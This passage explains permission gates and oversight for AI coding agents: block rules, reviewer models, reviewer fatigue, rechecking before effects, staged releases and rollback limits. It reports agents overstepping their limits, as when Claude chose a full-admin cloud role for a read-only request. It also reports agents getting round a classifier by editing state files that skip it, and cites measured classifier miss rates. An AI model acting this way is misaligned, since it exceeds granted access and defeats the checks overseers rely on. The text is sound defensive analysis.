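A simpler way to account for reach is to block certain kinds of action. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, its classifier had more than 20 default block rules, which Anthropic divides into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What the action makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy or leak data | Overwriting a project's shared history, mass-deleting cloud storage, sending internal data outside | Permanent loss, often at once |
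| Weaken security | Turning off logging, adding login keys or scheduled jobs, changing the agent's own permissions | Later actions that nobody notices or approves |
| Trust something unknown | Running code from an outside repository, searching for usable credentials | Harm by strangers' code, or with access meant for something else |
| Skip review or affect others | Pushing directly to the main branch, releasing to production, changing shared resources | Harm to users and colleagues |

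The rules against scheduled jobs and changes to the agent's own permissions are the clearest examples of scoring by reach. Adding a scheduled job does no harm by itself, but the job can keep running after the session, when the agent is no longer proposing actions for the gate to check. When an agent loosens its own permissions, it also does no immediate harm, but the change may let it take later actions without approval.

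The main advantage of such rules is that they don't require predicting an action's consequences. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked the action because the role allowed far more than the request required. The classifier didn't have to predict who might misuse the role or when.

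OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a reviewer model with similar categories. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer is designed to block leaks of private data, searches for credentials, lasting reductions in security and irreversible destruction.

### Incomplete lists and missing context

A list can't cover every dangerous action, and Anthropic's list of blocked actions has grown. Its current documentation describes about 45 kinds, including some that a simple measure of harm would miss. One is posting a comment such as `/deploy` or `/merge`, which is only text until an automated program executes it as a command. Another is starting a second agent that runs without approval or a sandbox.

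Anthropic has also relaxed one of auto mode's original rules, probably because it stopped too much routine work. An agent can now push to the main branch of the project it is working on, although the classifier still checks what the push contains. Pushes to branches whose names suggest a release, such as `production`, are judged separately. But in a project like AWS's demonstration, a push to main still starts a release, so it can affect as much as it did before.

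Whether an action is dangerous can depend on facts that a rule doesn't contain. Pushing code to a company's private repository is routine, but it would be a leak if the repository were public. By default, auto mode trusts only the working folder and the repositories already connected to it. Anthropic explains that it therefore blocks uploads to a team's own cloud storage until someone lists that storage as trusted.

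Users can override most of the rules by asking for the exact action. "Force-push this branch" permits the agent to overwrite the branch's history, while "clean up the repo" does not. The override prevents many false alarms, but consent doesn't reduce an action's reach. It is also a good safeguard only if users know what they are permitting. Crane would presumably have approved the PocketOS token, because he thought it only managed domains.

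An agent can also achieve a forbidden result by a route the rules don't cover. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode shortly after its release with 128 requests that left the target or the risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe ones. Edits to project files, which skip the classifier, made up 36.8% of the 253 actions. When the usual command for cleaning up old files was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state. A score based on the resulting state would treat the edit and the command alike.

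Even among the 160 actions that the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and stopped 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The rates still suggest that the rules work much worse when the user hasn't said exactly what the agent may touch.

### Stops per 10,000 actions

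A worst-case score would have a different problem with ordinary programming. Nearly every commit to a company's main product can reach production, where a bad enough line could bring the product down. Unless the gate can verify that a change is harmless, fixing a typo in an error message gets the same score as rewriting the payment system.

Suppose agents make 10,000 harmless commits, 9,000 of them to programs that run in production. A worst-case gate would stop all 9,000. At $10 per human review, reviewing them would cost $90,000.

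Real gates stop far fewer actions because they also check what the action does and what the user asked for. On real tool calls, Auto mode's false-alarm rate was 8.5% for its fast filter and 0.4% after the careful second reading. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable figures for Codex, which runs most actions in a sandbox with limited file access and no network.

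| Gate | Stops per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|
| Worst-case score, invented commits | 9,000 |
| Auto mode, fast filter alone | 850 |
| Codex, asking a person whenever an action leaves the sandbox | 720 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 40 |
| Codex, reviewer model | 7 |

The rows come from different kinds of work, and the Codex figures include any actions that should have been stopped, but the two Codex rows come from the same 10,000 actions. Whether an action leaves the sandbox depends only on what it can reach, and a person would have had to approve 720 actions for that reason. The reviewer model approved 713 of them. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue four times and asked the user three times.

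This saving has a drawback, since the reviewer model missed about 10% of the artificial overeager actions in OpenAI's tests. The sandbox boundary is also an imperfect measure of how far an action's effects can reach, because an agent can write faulty code inside the sandbox that somebody later releases to production.

A false alarm is less disruptive if it doesn't involve a person. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way, so most false alarms lead to just one retry. In an interactive session, auto mode returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If false alarms were evenly spread, the fast filter alone would produce 20 of them in about 235 calls, which could all fall within a single long task. With both stages, it would take about 5,000 calls.

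### How people respond to frequent stops

People often turn off approval prompts that interrupt them too much. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without approval, according to Anthropic, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all permission prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`, and such commands can do almost anything.

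People who keep the prompts may stop reading them. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, described earlier, the testers refused 143 of the planted dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 937. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who got that far may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

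The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't hurt their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But the gap is so large that accounting for these problems probably wouldn't reverse it for obviously dangerous commands. The experiment provides much less evidence about careful review of a few important decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

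Reviewer fatigue also changes where the threshold should be. Under the earlier rule, an action should be reviewed when its expected loss exceeds c/s, the cost of a review divided by the share of the loss it prevents. If a review costs $10 and prevents 17% of the expected loss, the threshold should be about $59. If stopping more harmless actions tires reviewers so much that each review prevents only 5% of the loss, reviews become less worthwhile and the threshold should rise to $200.

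A worst-case score is therefore better suited to choosing which actions get a cheap automated check than to choosing which ones interrupt a person. A second model could check all 9,000 commits for $450, at 5 cents each.

A gate can also respond to a high score by requesting a narrower action from the agent. In the token example, replacing the account token with the website token reduces the score from $674,000 to $20,000, and the agent can still finish its task. Clinton suggests going further when a company fears one outcome most. If that outcome is the deletion of its production database, the company can remove the delete operation from the agent's tools.

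## Checking again when the effect is about to occur

Every estimate described so far depends on what a gate can find out when the agent proposes an action. A company can also wait and estimate the stakes again just before the action takes effect. The action then has to pass two checks:

ŝ(a, x₀) ≤ τ at the proposal, and ŝ(a, x₁) ≤ τ at the effect

Here x₀ and x₁ are the information available to the gate at each time. The delay is useful only if it brings new information, such as test results, a change in circumstances or the rest of the agent's task. Otherwise, the later check will mostly repeat the mistakes of the earlier one.

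### Holding effects until the task ends

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe software that holds back the effects of an agent's actions until it has checked the whole task. Cordon makes the agent's file changes in a temporary copy and puts its messages and web requests in an outbox. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks everything together, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards them all.

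Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and drafts a message to the team's chat. Reading logs and posting in the chat are both routine. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs, so its final check can catch the leak.

Chen and colleagues tested an agent on 45 risky tasks. With no protection, it broke a policy in all 45. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14 violations in time, noticed 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of violation Cordon looks for, so its perfect score is less impressive. When a preset policy approved every held effect, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, and a human approver would add much more time.

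Cordon's horizon is the end of the task, which is too short for a dormant fault or a forgotten token.

### Tying approval to one exact action

Circumstances can change during any wait between approval and effect. In an example from *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), a coding agent asks to write to a file, and another session changes the file before the user answers. The user's approval then refers to a version that no longer exists, and the write could erase the other session's work.

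European payment rules link a customer's approval to one amount and one payee, so changing either cancels the approval. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply the same standard to software that runs agents. Of the eight products they could assess, four could run an action different from the one the user had approved.

The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* describes a stricter design. In its example, an agent preparing to publish a makeup quiz lists the student, the opening and closing times, the exact questions, and conditions that must hold, such as nobody having attempted the quiz yet. The software turns this list into a digest, a short code that changes if any detail changes. The teacher's approval covers only that digest, works once and expires after 15 minutes. Just before publishing, the software compares the current digest with the approved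 one and rechecks the conditions. If anything is different, it stops and prepares a new request.

The reviewer should also see the actual request rather than the agent's description of it. Kodathala and colleagues tested this using 15 language models as approvers instead of people. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read a card generated from the request. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials.

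Even the exact action that a user approved can have extra effects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that marks an invoice as paid, which causes the database to add a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, makes the change provisionally, compares the resulting changes with what the user approved, and cancels them if the two differ. The approval also lapses if, for instance, the company has since blocked the vendor. On 206 business tasks, EffectMatch let every correct change through and stopped every incorrect one that the researchers introduced. But it can check only the changes it can observe, and it does so before anyone has had time to react to them.

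Bhadane and Yerramsetti (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, replayed 42 scripted cases in which 15 approvals later became invalid. Their system held 14 of the actions and compensated for the fifteenth, which had already taken effect. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, so the results don't show how often approvals become invalid in practice.

Conditions can also be too strict. Suppose a team makes 30 commits in an eight-hour day, and an agent's approved change waits an hour before it runs. If any new commit cancels the approval, the approval has about a 2% chance of lasting the hour. If only commits to related files cancel it, and one commit in 50 touches those files, the chance is about 93%. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) therefore measures both how many invalid actions a check lets through and how many valid ones it keeps.

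Software can do most of this rechecking and send an action back to a person only when something relevant has changed. This limits the added work for reviewers, who already tire of approving every action once.

### Releasing a commit in stages

A company can approve a commit when the agent proposes it and require separate approval to release it, when test results and a list of the systems that will receive the change are available. The company can then release the change to a small share of users, such as 1%, and estimate the stakes again from live error rates. If the change fails at this stage, the other 99% of users are unaffected.

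A small first stage can miss rare failures. If a fault breaks one request in 100,000, a stage that handles 50,000 requests has about a 39% chance of including a failure, and one that handles 500,000 has about a 99% chance. If the fault needs a trigger that hasn't occurred yet, as in the Google outage, ordinary requests won't reveal it, however many the stage handles.

Microsoft has published figures on how staging affects rollout times for Azure Front Door, its service for delivering websites from more than 210 locations. Customers' settings used to reach every location in 5 to 10 minutes. New versions of the service's own software take two to three weeks, and Microsoft acknowledges that some faults still get through.

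*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes a staged release of customer settings that failed on 29 October 2025. The settings passed the health check at every stage because the fault was in a clean-up step that ran later. The release therefore reached the whole network, and the system saved the bad settings as its "last known good" copy, which it would use to undo a failed release. When the clean-up ran, servers crashed worldwide.

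Microsoft added stages and longer waits, which raised the delay to about 45 minutes. It also made each server finish processing new settings before reporting that it was healthy, so that such a fault would appear within 10 seconds. Every server now also has a separate process that loads new settings first and handles no customer traffic. A second *Azure Front Door* post (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a January 2026 drill, deliberately faulty settings crashed this process, and the update stopped within about five seconds without affecting customers. By March, the delay was down to about 20 minutes.

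The drill repeated a kind of failure that Microsoft already knew about, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones. But the redesign shows that a company can sometimes catch a delayed effect without waiting longer, by making the effect happen while the check is still running.

Staging also fails if a change bypasses it. Earlier that October, Microsoft's engineers had caused a smaller Azure Front Door outage when a manual clean-up bypassed the protection system. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes another incident, in which paused updates resumed on many network gateways at once instead of in stages. Adding safeguards carries risk too. In February 2026, an automated task written for Cloudflare's programme of safer configuration changes caused an outage, according to Cloudflare (2026). Cloudflare finished the programme that May, as it announced in *Code Orange* (2026).

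### Access that expires

An agent that needs to change a web address could get a token that works for an hour and only for that website. If the agent later tried to delete something, the gate would estimate the stakes again. It could then use the operation, the target and whether the original task was still open, none of which was certain when it issued the token.

Expiry and rechecking prevent different losses. If a token has a 0.1% chance of misuse each day, making it expire after one day instead of a year reduces its total chance of misuse from about 31% to 0.1%. Expiry would not help if the agent misused the token within an hour of receiving it, so sensitive operations still need a check when they occur.

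*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the practice of not checking again as "checked once, trusted forever". For example, software may verify an add-on's signature at installation but never again.

An automated recheck can take seconds, but a human one may take hours, and an agent that needs approval at 2 a.m. could wait until morning. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends passing unanswered requests to another reviewer and then falling back to a safe option, usually blocking the action. Because a block can stop the agent partway through a sequence, a company should get approval before the agent starts any sequence that would be dangerous to leave half finished.

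To reduce the delay, AWS lets a reviewer approve a routine operation once for repeated use. Each such approval should cover a specific command or resource, and the company should be able to withdraw it. For riskier operations, AWS advises either refusing standing approval or reconfirming it at set intervals.

### Messages that wait before sending

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) use the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Their system lets the agent make the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email until the whole transaction is ready to go through. They tested several methods on 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because another step had failed.

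| Method | Wrong emails sent |
|---|---|
| Send at once, with no protection | 500 of 500 |
| Send, then try to make up for it | 400 of 500 |
| Go back to a saved point and retry | 200 of 500 |
| Hold until the transaction is ready | 0 of 500 |
| Hold, but with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 of 500 |

Every method also delivered 500 emails that should have gone out. The test shows that a hold works when the new information is that a step failed and the software can identify which actions it can't undo. Atomix doesn't judge content, so the test doesn't show whether a hold would catch a false or harmful email.

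For a message saying that a server is idle, the gate could measure the server's traffic again after 10 minutes. The best length of a hold depends on how quickly such information arrives. A hold of length *t* is worthwhile if

p × d(t) × L > k × t

where p is the chance that the message would cause a loss L, d(t) is the chance that the hold reveals the problem in time, and k is the cost of delay per minute. Suppose that p is 1 in 1,000, L is $20,000 and k is 20 cents. If a 10-minute hold would reveal a quarter of the problems, it saves $5 and costs $2. If an hour would reveal 40%, it saves $8 but costs $12. A warning about a fire or an outage should usually go out at once, because k is so high.

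### What undoing a change leaves behind

A later check can be less strict if someone can undo the action, but undoing it often requires preparation. For example, nobody can rebuild a deleted database from the command that deleted it. In *CoAgent* (2026), each tool therefore saves what is needed to reverse its action before it acts. CoAgent can't reverse external emails or payments, so it makes the tools that send them wait until the agents ahead of them have finished.

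Ordinary undo commands can also miss some changes. Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on five scripted failures that left a project in a bad state, running each one three times. Cordon restored the project well enough for work to continue in all 15 runs, typically in about 4 milliseconds. Git's restore command succeeded in none, because it left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. A more thorough clean-up succeeded in 12 but didn't restore changed file permissions.

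Outside the agent's own files, an undo usually leaves more behind:

| Undo | What it restores | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Close a shared folder | The old permissions | Copies that outsiders have made |
| Reverse a commit | The old code | Data that the new code deleted or corrupted |
| Cancel a booking | The customer's free dates | A cancellation fee |
| Correct a message | Accurate information, if the recipient reads it | Decisions already made and time already spent |

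An action may also be reversible only for a limited time. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services report to an agent whether it can reverse a request, by what deadline and with what exceptions. For example, a cloud provider might cancel a rented server but keep the payment. A gate could use the reversal deadline to schedule its next check.

*Always-On Agents* (2026) examined 435 works on long-running agents and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back changes.

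### When a later check can prevent the loss

A later check can prevent a loss only if three conditions hold:

- The effect passes through a point that the operator controls.
- Warning signs appear before the check ends.
- Someone can still stop or reverse the action.

The known cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Case | Point of control | Warning in time | Still stoppable or reversible |
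|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's oversized file | Sending the file to the network | Yes, if a few machines had received it first | Yes |
| Google's quota check | Releasing the code, then the policy update | Not during the release, but yes if one region had received the update first | Yes |
| Microsoft's Windows fix | Releasing the fix | No, not for more than three months | Only slowly |
| PocketOS deletion | The request to Railway | Yes, in the request itself | Yes, with a delay before deletion |
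| False police tip | Submitting the form | Only in the text of the tip | Not reliably after submission |
| Malicious package | Uploading the package | Only in the package itself | Not on systems that had run it |

For Cloudflare and Google, the best place for a later check was the file or policy update that spread worldwide within seconds or minutes, rather than the change that introduced the problem. Sending the file or update to one region first would have caused a short delay but probably prevented most of the damage.

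A dormant fault like Microsoft's is much harder to catch. A release check would have had to stay open for more than three months to catch it, and holding back every fix for that long would leave known problems unrepaired. Microsoft could instead have checked again when conditions changed. A test of peak traffic on the newer machines before the maintenance that reduced its capacity might have revealed the fault, but engineers would have had to think of the test without knowing that the fault existed.

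With the police tip, waiting would have added almost no information, because any further signs of harm would have appeared at the police department, where Anthropic couldn't see them.

In the backup example, no gate can stop the disk from failing, but the first missed backup would be visible the next morning, so a check scheduled for the day after any change to backups could find the problem almost three weeks before the disk failed.

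### Guidance on checking at several points

Governments and industry groups increasingly recommend oversight at more than one point. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system and override or reverse its output. Under Singapore's framework for AI agents, organisations should set checkpoints for human approval, including before irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated checks before an action, during it and across several steps. The paper classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible.

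These documents set out requirements or advice, and neither Partnership on AI nor AWS reports testing whether its recommended checks reduce harm. Companies may lack this evidence too. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build products with AI agents. The developers used human oversight, access limits and other controls, but had no reliable way to tell whether those controls worked.
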